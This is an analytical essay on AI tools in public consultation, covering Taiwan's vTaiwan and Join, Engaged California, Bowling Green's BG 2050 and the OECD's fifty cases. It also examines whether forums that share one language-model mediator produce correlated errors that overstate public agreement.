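The government's platform, Join, opened a few months after vTaiwan. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can start a petition there, and if it gets 5,000 supporters, the relevant agencies must give a reasoned response, though they don't have to agree with the petition. By June 2022 people had made 13,853 proposals, of which 289, about 2 per cent, had reached the threshold.

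A group of women running start-ups wanted Taiwan to lift its restrictions on menstrual cups. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks and reviewed how other countries classified the product. The authorities approved their proposal in March 2017.

Most petitions involve much less discussion than a vTaiwan topic, but each month participation officers vote on two cases to take to meetings modelled on vTaiwan's, with civil servants as facilitators. Join has also used Polis, including on a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse, which drew votes from more than 10,000 people. Participants first argued over whether caning was too harsh or too mild, but eventually agreed on prevention, such as alcohol locks in cars.

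Join covers any subject, and its users are older and less technical than vTaiwan's. Tang said it had more than 10 million visitors by 2020, in a country of 23 million, although a visitor may only read a page. Tang also found senior civil servants more resistant to Join, because they did not readily see online commenters as having expertise.

### Consultations on AI

Tang had hoped that the law setting up a digital ministry would also make vTaiwan's results binding on officials. The ministry opened in August 2022 with democratic participation in its remit, as Tang explained in a *Speech at LSE IDEAS*. A month later, Bertelsmann Stiftung reported that the government could still refuse vTaiwan's topics.

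In 2023 the ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis for "Alignment Assemblies" on AI. Tang told Democracy Technologies that the assemblies were meant to find out which AI risks worried people most and share these with leading industry experts, who could respond. The industry owed participants no answer, whereas in the Uber case a ministry with authority over taxis had to answer in public and could change the rules.

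Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang for *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* in October 2026, after Tang had left the ministry. They discussed whether citizens' assemblies could help decide how to regulate AI, given that opinion polls show only broadly what people want. Such an assembly would avoid vTaiwan's reliance on self-selected participants, but it needs a commitment from government just as much.

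### How binding the link should be

vTaiwan lost the alcohol agreement because the government's duty to respond was weak. A new government could drop the agreement, along with everything else its predecessor had left behind, without telling the 450 participants what was wrong with it. This is decoupling, similar to what happened with the Canadian assemblies on electoral reform. Ministries could also keep their most contentious subjects out of the process, and people had less reason to make an effort next time.

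A duty to carry out the results would have coupled the online tool tightly to lawmaking, and the Uber case shows how that could have gone badly. The participants were self-selected, and the camp that was larger on the third day was the smaller one a month later. Some of their shared suggestions conflicted. Evidence about drivers' incomes and the oversupply of taxis came up only after the voting, too late to change a binding result. Unelected moderators had written early versions of several winning statements. Binding results would also have given Uber and the taxi firms a strong incentive to flood the conversation with their supporters.

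Tang did not want vTaiwan to compete with parliament for legitimacy, and thought it worked best early on, when ministers knew little about a subject. These are good reasons not to make the results binding, but not to reject a legal duty to respond to them. Under such a duty, each part of the system would still make its own decisions, as in the ideal of loose coupling, but would have to explain them publicly. Join shows that a government can accept this duty for hundreds of petitions. The failed digital communications bill would have extended it to citizen-run forums and kept it in force after a minister left. But the duty could have saved part of the alcohol agreement only if it had also applied when a government dropped a result its predecessor had accepted.

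## Where the tools are used and what they have changed

Taiwan's consultations left transcripts, draft bills and interviews from which outsiders could work out what the online stage had contributed. Few other programmes have left so much, and accounts of them often treat the use of a tool as if it were influence. Suppose a council asks residents on Polis about rerouting a bus. Claims about the result can rest on five levels of evidence:

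1. Use: residents voted.
2. Delivery: the results reached the councillors.
3. Answer: the councillors explained publicly what they made of the results.
4. Change: they moved the route.
5. Difference: there is reason to think they would otherwise have left it alone, for example because their draft plan from before the consultation kept the old route.

Only evidence of difference establishes influence, since the councillors may have been planning to move the route anyway.

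### The OECD's fifty cases

The widest survey of the field is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, co-financed the work. The researchers collected 50 cases from 22 countries by desk research and sorted the tools into nine types.

| Type | What the tool does | Example |
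|---|---|---|
| Information development | Writes and adapts texts and images | Swindon, England, turns technical documents into an easy-to-read format |
| Sense-making | Groups and summarises contributions | Cambridge, England, analysed comments on neighbourhood design |
| Translation | Lets people take part in their own language | The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe accepted contributions in 24 languages |
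| Transcription | Turns speech into text, or text into speech | Facilitators of a Belgian citizens' panel on AI recorded its discussions |
| Virtual assistance | Answers questions in a chat | Bogotá's chatbot Chatico works through WhatsApp |
| Moderation | Filters spam and abuse | A Slovak president's office screened comments on social media |
| Facilitation | Helps to run a live discussion | A program shared out speaking time among 514 Chileans |
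| Simulation | Pictures possible futures | Helsinki residents redesigned three streets |
| Participation architecture | Organises a whole online discussion | Polis in Finland and Austria |

The most common uses of AI in public participation are sense-making, chatbots and translation. Chatbots and translation mainly help people find a consultation and take part in it. Only sense-making mainly affects what officials eventually read, so governments could adopt a lot of AI for participation without much changing how people's views reach officials.

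The OECD found that most governments use the tools ad hoc or in pilots, and that local governments are ahead of national ones. Interest is high. Of the 200 examples of AI in government that the OECD had collected earlier, 29 concerned participation and open government, more than any other area except public services.

The study provides much less evidence about influence. The OECD warns that its findings do not generalise beyond the 50 cases. Desk research finds cases that someone has written up, and organisers have little reason to write up a consultation that had no effect. Most case descriptions also end with the tool's output. In 2024, for example, more than 18,000 people used Polis in the innovation lab Sitra's national exercise, "What do you think, Finland?". The account describes how the software mapped their opinions but not what any official did in response.

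The virtual assembly in which DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine had 200 participants. The OECD reports that the tool improved consensus-building in an assembly of 5,734 people, but that figure counts everyone who took part in DeepMind's training and testing.

### Rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires

California's Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, a state website for public deliberation. Its first topic was going to be social media rules for young people. After fires destroyed parts of Altadena and Pacific Palisades in January 2025, senior officials changed the topic with only weeks to go, according to The Democracy Column.

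Between March and 16 May, as Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* describes, participants rated the importance of ten recovery topics and commented on them. Specialists in policy and disaster relief, working with community leaders and generative AI, turned 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. Participants then discussed these online and voted on them, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* presents the five most popular as an action plan:

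- bury power lines and make equipment safer (92 per cent average support)
- improve water systems for firefighting (87 per cent)
- build communication networks that work when phone masts fail (86 per cent)
- publish a directory of financial help (82 per cent)
- set up teams to guide people through permits (82 per cent)

Nearly 8,000 people had signed up for California's online platform by July (Governor of California, 2025), but far fewer took part. The California Office of Data and Innovation invited more than 3,000 affected residents and counted 3,977 votes across all the options, an average of about 209 per option. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, a May 2026 opinion article in the Miami Herald, reports more than 900 fire-affected participants.

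Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, credits the pilot with civil discussion of a painful subject, but thinks it needed more representative recruitment and deeper deliberation. A short written exchange suited people who had lost their homes but was less suited to difficult trade-offs, and the winning options contained few of them. The option on burying power lines, for instance, left out the cost and who would pay.

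For each of the five priorities, the state published a list of actions under way and actions to come, which is more than most consultations get. It is harder to find a decision that the consultation changed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order to speed up the burying of power lines in March 2025, the same month participants left their first comments and well before anyone voted on the options. The list also includes full water tanks, quicker permits and mortgage relief, which a competent government would probably have arranged after a disaster of this size without the consultation.

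On communications, participants wanted networks that keep working when phone masts and cables fail, such as mesh networks, in which devices pass messages directly to one another. The actions listed in response do not quite match this request, because they are mostly about warnings: clearer wording, better geographic targeting, more tests and an outside review. These are sensible after the confusion during the fires, but clearer alerts do not help people whose phones have no signal.

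Renters have the strongest claim to have changed something. The state reports that they asked not to be left out and that Los Angeles County's recovery fund includes direct rental assistance, but it does not say whether the county added this assistance after they asked.

Supporters have described the results more confidently. A commentary on ArcaMax claims that the plan is "visibly shaping decisions" and gives the burying of utilities as its first example, although the governor's order came earlier. Weinberg first writes that residents' input translates directly into coordinated action, then later that the pilot showed "a developing connection" between the two. The second description fits the evidence better. Weinberg also calls for independent evaluation, which would be valuable because the Carnegie Endowment, a partner in the programme, published this assessment.

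### A 25-year plan in Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, which contains the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and expects about 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the elected head of the county government, set up the BG 2050 initiative to plan for this growth. About 100 volunteers, many of them local leaders, formed eight groups on subjects such as housing, tourism and public health. Gorman told Government Technology that he had not thought it possible to get useful input from thousands of other residents.

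In early 2025, Google's technology incubator Jigsaw and a local strategy firm, InnoEngine, ran a Polis conversation about Warren County, Kentucky, called "What Could BG Be?". According to the project's *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. That is about 131 votes each, four times the median in Gelauff's sample of Polis conversations. Turnout was equal to about one in twenty county residents. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* compares it instead to the population of Bowling Green alone, which gives one in ten.

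Jigsaw's Sensemaker program, which uses Google's Gemini model, sorted the statements into 12 topics and 70 subtopics for a public report. The volunteer groups studied the results alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine combined these into nine priorities. The initiative presented them to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026 as Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026).

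The residents' views therefore passed through a language model, eight committees and a consulting firm before they reached the people who govern the county. Readers can check some of what survived because the initiative also had the votes analysed for the county's next comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. BG 2050 (2026) published this analysis three weeks before the nine priorities. It sorts the results by planning category and notes where opinion groups agreed.

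The priorities reflect much of what residents said. Residents strongly supported farmland protection, a wider range of housing and help for start-ups, and the priorities include all three. Residents were unenthusiastic about calling Bowling Green a "tech hub" and disliked calling it an "AI capital". The priorities include shared laboratories for companies working with AI, but don't use either slogan.

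Other popular requests are missing. Walkability was one of the clearest priorities in the dataset, with overwhelming support for more sidewalks and safer crossings, and traffic congestion was among residents' most immediate concerns. The infrastructure priority covers worker shuttles, greenways and other alternatives to driving, but not sidewalks or congestion. The volunteers may have left these to the comprehensive plan, where the analysis gives both a prominent place. If so, the plan provides the kind of redundancy that Neblo and White recommend.

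Residents complained most about traffic on Scottsville Road. Seven years earlier, in the 2018 conversation that Connor examined, they had used the same software, Polis, to ask for better traffic flow on that road. The county has grown quickly since then, so officials may have made improvements that new traffic cancelled out, but residents have still made the same request twice.

Gorman told Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that he was gratified by the consensus on larger ideas, such as redeveloping the riverfront, which had over 80 per cent positive feedback. The riverfront is among the nine priorities, but Warren County describes parks and whitewater activities there as already in development. The votes gave officials useful evidence that a project they had already begun was popular, but did not change their plans.

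The nine priorities are recommendations, and many would need money from the city, the state or private investors. The last proposes five-year plans with milestones after one and three years, which residents could use to check progress. The National Association of Counties reports that it gave BG 2050 a 2026 planning award, and the online conversation inspired a national project called "We the People", according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*. When the conversation ended, MIT Technology Review (2025) wrote that the real test was whether the government would act on the results, and it is too early to tell whether the county will.

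### How far the cases got

European programmes have attracted more participants than either American one, but accounts of them tend to end earlier in the process. In 2024, Germany's Forum Against Fakes addressed disinformation through an assembly of 120 randomly selected citizens and three online consultations, in which the public proposed ideas, commented on the assembly's drafts and voted on the final recommendations. The OECD presents the forum as an example of digital participation, not specifically of AI. Nearly 424,000 people took part, and the organisers presented 15 recommendations to the interior ministry. The OECD's account ends there, although a follow-up should have been possible because Bertelsmann Stiftung, which designed and ran the forum, also co-financed the OECD study.

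The European Union has used AI mostly to collect people's views. Its translation software let people contribute to the Conference on the Future of Europe in any official language. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) adds that organisers tested tools for combining contributions in the Conference's European Citizens' Panels, but reports no effect on the panels' recommendations or on EU law. The Good Lobby (2026) observes that the EU has plenty of consultation websites but often no guarantee that the results will affect any decision.

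In 2024 Cambridge surveyed residents about the design of its northern neighbourhoods, drafted five principles from the results, and asked residents to comment on the draft. Staff used a sense-making tool to analyse the comments. Residents could at least see how the city had interpreted their survey responses before it finalised the principles.

| Case | Results reached officials | Officials answered | A decision changed | Reason to think it would otherwise have been different |
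|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you think, Finland?" | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Forum Against Fakes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Cambridge design principles | Yes | Yes, with a draft | New draft text | None reported |
| Bowling Green | Yes | Yes | Not yet, recommendations only | None |
| Engaged California | Yes | Yes, for each priority | Not shown | None, and one key order came first |
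| vTaiwan on Uber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak, for the new class of taxi |
| vTaiwan on online alcohol sales | Yes | Yes | A bill, later withdrawn | Fairly good, as the ministry had been stuck for years |

The best evidence of difference comes from the alcohol case, which ended in failure for reasons that had nothing to do with the tool.

The last column is mostly empty because nobody collected the evidence, though doing so would take little effort. An agency could publish its plans before a consultation opens, then mark what it changed afterwards. California could have separated the actions already planned in March 2025 from those that officials added later. Without such a record, there is no good way to prove that a programme changed a decision, even when it did.

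### Who would take part

A tool can only pass on the views of people who are willing to use it. The most careful evidence on this willingness is a German survey experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch. They recruited 1,850 respondents from an online panel in February 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from twelve, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or recruiting a balanced group. An AI did the task in three of the descriptions, and a human did it in the other three.

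After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part. The average answer was 3.95, and AI lowered it by 0.30. This is a small effect, about 15 per cent of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much answers vary. People also answered five questions about the quality of the process, such as whether it was fair and whether they trusted it. AI lowered the score on these questions by 0.29, about 22 per cent of a standard deviation.

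People objected most to AI doing the tasks that designers consider most promising. They preferred humans to summarise contributions, highlight and organise arguments, and combine opinions, but were about equally happy for an AI or a human to check facts. This comparison between tasks was exploratory, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had not preregistered it. If the pattern holds up, the public is most sceptical of sense-making tools, which are among the types that governments use most.

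The penalty was larger for people who saw greater risks in AI. It was 0.30 for someone of average concern, and the estimates were about 0.47 for someone one standard deviation more concerned and 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less concerned. It was also larger for people who saw few benefits in AI or who doubted that a machine could have a personality or a sense of humour. How people felt about technology in general made no difference.

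Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", distinct from the familiar divides in education and income. They found that neither education nor income predicted interest in deliberation overall. But they tested only whether the penalty varied with attitudes to technology and AI and with experience of using AI, so the study does not establish whether it is larger for people with less education or income.

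This matters especially when the topic is AI. Engaged California's next deliberation, which began in May 2026, covers how the state should respond to the economic effects of AI. If the invitation mentions that an AI will summarise the discussion, it may put off some of the people who worry most about the technology, and the results would then understate public concern about AI.

The experiment measured reactions to a description, and people may feel differently once they have tried a tool. DeepMind's participants generally favoured both its mediator and its live facilitator, but they had already agreed to take part. Google Cloud reports that 83 per cent of local residents surveyed in Warren County expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. Google supplied the software, and the figure measures hope for the plan more than willingness to join. Still, it suggests that people can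 dislike an "AI capital" slogan and accept the use of AI to sort their comments.

If organisers hid the AI to avoid the penalty, participants who found out later would have good reason to feel deceived. The OECD recommends that governments be open about their use of AI and offer low-tech alternatives to people with limited digital access. These alternatives would also help people who can use the tool but do not want to.

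### Whether cheaper listening is enough

The main argument for these tools is that they greatly reduce the staff time needed to listen to the public. Officials cannot act on views they have not heard, and hearing thousands of people takes more staff than most agencies have. With the tools, more views should reach officials, and the system should suffer less from decoupling.

Analysing public responses takes a lot of staff time, and there is good evidence that the tools reduce it. A British consultation with 30,000 responses needs about 25 analysts for three months, according to the OECD. Cambridge's consultation team estimated that its software halved the time needed to analyse written comments, and Google Cloud claims an average saving of 28 days of work in Warren County. The last two figures come from a user and a seller, but the savings are too large to be imaginary. Weinberg reports that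 AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, work through more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question, which would previously have been impossible for a local government.

Gorman told Government Technology that he wanted to hear from thousands of residents but had assumed he could not. Once he could, the volunteer groups set aside time to go through the results. Cost had been a barrier in his case, and removing it brought new views into the plan.

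However, cost is a poor explanation of why a department ignores an ordinary consultation. Consult's developers estimate that it could save the British government 75,000 hours a year. Spread over about 600 consultations, that is 125 hours each, or three to four weeks of one person's work. The saving would be far greater for a few enormous consultations, which raise the average.

An OECD study attributes the gap between participation and decisions to political and administrative causes. Some governments lack the political will to act on what people say. Many run one-off consultations with no commitment to use the results, or consult only because a law requires it. Departments fail to coordinate, so people are consulted several times on overlapping subjects and grow tired of answering. The study is otherwise favourable to AI, but it reports a consensus in the research literature that neither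 AI nor any other digital technology can close this gap.

In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than in 2021. People may underestimate how responsive their governments are. But if they expect their answers to have no effect, AI tools that make those answers easier to read give them no new reason to respond.

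Even willing officials may be unable to act on what they hear. Weinberg argues that the technology for large-scale deliberation already exists and that the remaining constraints are political and bureaucratic. Public bodies lack people who understand AI, procurement rules that suit it, and the capacity to audit what they buy. Much of this affects whether they can run the tools responsibly, rather than whether they can act on the results. A city with excellent technical staff may still have no money for sidewalks. In Los Angeles, learning that people wanted their power lines underground took six months, but construction will take several more years.

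The tools help with two of Neblo and White's four conditions for influence. They improve awareness, because officials can learn what thousands of people think, and translatability, because the results arrive in a form officials can read. They do little for receptivity, the willingness to engage, or flexibility, the room to act. When either of these is missing, better information does not influence what officials do.

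If the tools make consultations almost free, agencies could hold them without intending to use the results, and several agencies could ask the same people similar questions. Nobody has shown that the tools have had this effect, but the OECD finds consultation fatigue even where analysis is still expensive.

Supporters can give a better reply than cost by pointing to Weinberg's suggestion that organisers and independent auditors use AI to compare what participants recommended with what a government later did, and publish the comparison. Ignoring participants would then be more embarrassing, which might make officials more willing to act on the recommendations as well as better informed about them. An agency that wants to avoid embarrassment is unlikely to commission such a comparison, but journalists or campaigners could produce one if the deliberation's results and the government's later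 decisions were public.

The cost argument therefore holds where officials already want to know what people think and lack only the staff to find out, as in Warren County. Elsewhere, officials first have to commit to considering what participants say. In the assessment of Engaged California, Weinberg proposes giving participants a formal role, such as making their recommendations the basis for future legislation, and telling them about it at the outset. Legislators could still amend or reject the resulting bill, but they would have to do it in public.

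## What happens when many forums rely on the same model

Suppose 25 towns each hold a forum on asylum policy. The forums never communicate, but each uses an AI mediator built on the same language model. If the model tends to leave out worries about school places, most of the 25 reports will omit them. If the supplier updates the model, all the reports may change together. A minister may conclude from the reports' similarity that the country agrees.

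The 25 forums are tightly coupled even though they have no contact with each other. A tool can tighten coupling in three ways:

- Its output binds a decision, as vTaiwan's would have done if the government had been obliged to carry out the results.
- Several forums depend on the same underlying model, which is shared-model dependence.
- Statements that a model drafts change the opinions that it later collects.

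A government has to decide to make results binding, so people can argue about it beforehand. But forums can come to depend on the same model, and feedback from drafted statements can develop, without anyone deciding on either.

### How many independent forums 25 are worth

A forum's error is the gap between what its report says and what a perfectly faithful report would have said. The variance of these errors, s, measures how large they typically are. Their correlation, r, measures how far two forums tend to err in the same direction on the same question, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always match. If k forums all have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation, then the error of their average has this variance:

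variance of the average = s × (r + (1 − r)/k)

To see why, split each error into a part common to all the forums, with variance rs, and a part peculiar to one forum, with variance (1 − r)s. Averaging divides the variance of the peculiar parts by k, because they partly cancel out, but it leaves the common part as it was. Independent forums have no common part, so the variance of their average is simply s/k. Comparing the two gives the number of independent forums that would be equally informative:

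equivalent independent forums = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, the 25 towns are equivalent to 25/8.2, or about three, independent forums. If each report typically misstates local support for a policy by 10 percentage points, the average of the 25 reports would typically be off by 5.7 points, compared with 2 points if the reports were independent.

| Correlation between forums | 5 forums | 25 forums | 100 forums | Upper limit |
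|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However many forums there are, they provide at most as much information as 1/r independent forums, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, even 100 forums would give the minister less information than four forums whose errors were unrelated.

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, because nobody has measured r for real mediators. Forums without AI are not fully independent either, since their members follow the same news and their organisers may invite the same experts, so the effect of a shared model depends on how much correlation it adds. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. A model that always leaned the same way would add a bias that no number of forums could reduce.

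### Parallel shifts in the virtual citizens' assembly

The closest evidence from real participants comes from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. Tessler and colleagues put the same nine questions to every group, so they could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. In exploratory analyses, they found some evidence that groups did so on five of the nine questions.

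| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

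On asylum, a minority view became a narrow majority view. The assembly had at least 40 groups of at most five people, but they all used the same machine, so their results may not be independent. If the results had a correlation of 0.3, 40 groups would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

The machine may not have caused the shifts. Habermas's theory predicts that people who deliberate freely tend to reach a common position, and some arguments may have been better than others. The shifts also do not fit a simple party slant, because easier asylum appeals more to the left and national pride more to the right.

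Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the model explained the shifts. For each group, they calculated the share of statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, using the same line from "no" to "yes" on which they had measured minority weight. They then checked whether groups with a higher share moved further towards agreeing. The relationship was weak, and one at least that strong would appear by chance about 15 per cent of the time. They took this as evidence against model bias as the cause.

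The test compares groups, so it could miss an influence that affected them all. Suppose every statement on asylum opened with the dangers that refugees flee and left housing to the last sentence. All the groups might then move towards supporting easier entry, and the test would detect little because the statements hardly differed. The test also measures only how far a statement is for or against a proposal. A statement can match a group's midpoint and still influence which reasons people think about.

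The main experiments in the same paper add to this doubt, because the share of statements leaning towards the majority did not predict how far people moved towards it there either. Tessler and colleagues inferred that the content of the statements had moved people, rather than mere exposure to the majority's view. If content can move people without affecting this kind of score, slanted content could too. The claim in the paper's one-page summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI" is therefore too strong.

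Researchers could have tested what caused the shifts by putting the same questions to groups randomly assigned to this model, a different model or a human mediator. If all the groups shifted alike, the cause would probably be the arguments or the news, but the minister would have reason to discount shifts that depended on the mediator.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Research on correlated errors has mostly used exams and other tasks with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. For 349 models on a harder set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

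Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models could therefore reduce each forum's errors while making the remaining errors more similar across forums.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error does not account for the whole difference. But the result matters for the redundancy that Neblo and White recommend, because twenty routes to officials offer much less protection if they all tend to reject the same things.

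*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for equivalent independent forums to language models. It had nine models from seven developers judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On three sets of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. On one set, their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

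People also make correlated errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth.

Other tests of model judges give similar figures. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between 13 judges ranged from 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the data, so any number of such judges would be worth at most two independent ones. Repeated ratings from one model are worth even less. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten of them were worth between one and two independent ratings.

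These correlations depend partly on how researchers measure them. Two models may both get a question wrong simply because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data of the kind Kim and colleagues had used and adjusted for how hard each question was. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some pairs of models became slightly negatively correlated.

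However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, which presumably resemble each other, the correlation almost vanished, because a mistake that all of them made looked like a hard question. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that monoculture is hard to measure in exactly the cases where it exists, and that the data cannot settle which explanation is right. Whether all the forums erred because of a shared model or because the question was hard to summarise makes little difference to a minister averaging their reports, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to buy a different model.

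Public deliberation differs from these exams. An exam gives every model the same question, whereas a mediator works from what each group wrote, so differences between groups should make its errors less alike. Participants can also reject or criticise a draft. But errors in how a mediator frames a dispute about asylum, for example, may be harder to identify than exam errors because there is no answer key.

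Omissions may also matter more than wrong answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites research in which the answers of 27 models contained a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. For their own study, Peter, Simperl and Devlin asked 29 models for climate solutions and sorted the answers into 48 topics to find out which solutions models mention less after developers train them as assistants. A consultation could use the same method to check which concerns a mediator tends to drop.

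Measuring r for mediators would take a new experiment, which could start from the questions and data DeepMind has published. Researchers could put each of several hundred questions to a few separate groups and have the same mediator write a statement for each group. Members would say where their group's statement misrepresented them and in which direction. The extent to which two groups' statements were wrong in the same way on the same question would give r. Repeating the work with other models and with human mediators would show how much of r came from sharing a model. Given what Jo and colleagues found, the human comparison is essential, because if only models were tested, they might all fail in the same way and make the question look difficult.

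### When a model's text comes back as opinion

A mediator's statements can also influence what people say in later consultations. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often preferred the final group statement to their own original opinion. Tessler and colleagues found that the more strongly people endorsed the statement, the more their later positions reflected the initial views of the others in their group.

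Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so it isn't a fault if the mediator's statement shifts participants' views. It becomes a problem if a town repeats the exercise a year later with the same mediator and many of the same people. Stronger support for the policy would look like confirmation of the first result, but part of it would be the effect of the first statement. The errors in the two results would be correlated, as they are when two forums share a model. Nobody has followed participants for long enough to know how large this effect is. An agency could check for it by also asking people who never saw the first statement.

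*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models a similar loop for writing style. Each writer moves towards a mixture of their own preferred style and the LLM's style, and developers may keep updating the LLM on what people write.

For example, suppose three people would choose "refugees" over "migrants" 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time on their own, the model does so 70 per cent of the time, and each person who uses it ends up halfway between their own preference and the model's. If the model never changes, they end up at 45, 60 and 75 per cent. If developers keep updating it on all three people's text, weighted equally, the model settles at 50 per cent and the writers at 35, 50 and 65. In both cases, the gap between the highest and lowest halves, from 60 points to 30. Updating the model changes the style that people converge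 on, but not how close together they end up.

In this theory, a fixed model pulls everyone towards its developers' default style, while an updated one pulls them towards the style of whoever supplies the most text. Separate models that adapt to each writer can preserve differences. Thejaswi and colleagues also find that people may conform more than is good for the group, because each gains from clear, standard prose and ignores what others lose when a distinctive voice disappears. Their results come from mathematics and simulations and concern style, not opinions. But choosing between words such as "refugees" and "migrants" is partly a choice about how to frame an issue, and people may write their consultation responses with the same chatbot that officials use to summarise them.

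When every participant is a model, variety can fall quickly. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* by Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), 25 agents running on one small open model discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or a country's political direction for ten rounds. The researchers gave the agents different occupations and opinions, split evenly between the two sides. When the same agents ran alone, each reading only its own earlier text, they still lost 44 per cent of the variance in their opinions on average, almost all of it the first time they reread their own text.

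Agents that read each other lost more of their variance in opinion. In 53 of 108 group discussions, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, often at an extreme rather than a compromise. Groups in which everyone read everyone lost 86 per cent of their variance. The loss was 70 per cent in one network where each agent read about six others, but 82 per cent in another sparse network, so fewer connections do not reliably prevent it. Prompts designed to preserve disagreement mostly delayed the convergence by about one round.

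The models were small, and Fadel and colleagues stress that their findings are not about people. The results are most directly relevant to systems such as HABERMOLT, where agents deliberate for their users and already tend to write alike.

### The argument against monoculture

Researchers call reliance on one algorithm across a whole field algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where a single pest can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. Applied to public forums, the argument runs like this:

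1. Many forums will come to use the same model.
2. Forums that share a model make more similar errors than forums that do not.
3. Similar errors remain when someone averages or compares the forums' reports.
4. Other parts of the system will not reliably catch these errors.
5. Agencies choose a mediator for their own forum and ignore the effect on the others.

The conclusion is that public decisions could get worse even though each agency had picked the best tool available.

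Many forums could plausibly come to share a model. The British government built Consult for use across departments. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues note that developers could also build a mediator like theirs by prompting general chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. That would make mediators cheap to build, and dozens of tools with different names might then run on three or four models.

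The exam results suggest that forums sharing a model would make similar errors, but this is untested for mediators. Averaging the forums' results would not remove such errors. Whether anyone else would catch them varies from case to case. If the 25 towns have lively local newspapers and members of parliament who hold surgeries, worries about school places will probably reach the minister anyway, though this is less likely if their offices use the same model to sort letters.

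Economic theory supports the claim about agencies' choices. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms hire from the same pool. Each firm does better using an accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, together they can hire weaker employees than if each had used its own, less accurate algorithm, because separate algorithms bring in more information. An agency choosing a mediator is in much the same position, because the shared model improves its own report but everyone loses an independent check.

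### One system built from many

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject much of the case against monoculture, a case that Raghavan helped to start. Their main example is hiring, where critics such as the philosopher Kathleen Creel fear that if firms share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people are out of work.

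This reply does not work for forums. When a firm hires the top applicant, the next firm has to choose someone else. When a forum reports the most common concern, other forums can still report it, so all 25 can report the same concern and omit the same others. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for film awards, since every jury can give its prize to the same actor, and reporting concerns from a public consultation is more like giving a film award than hiring someone.

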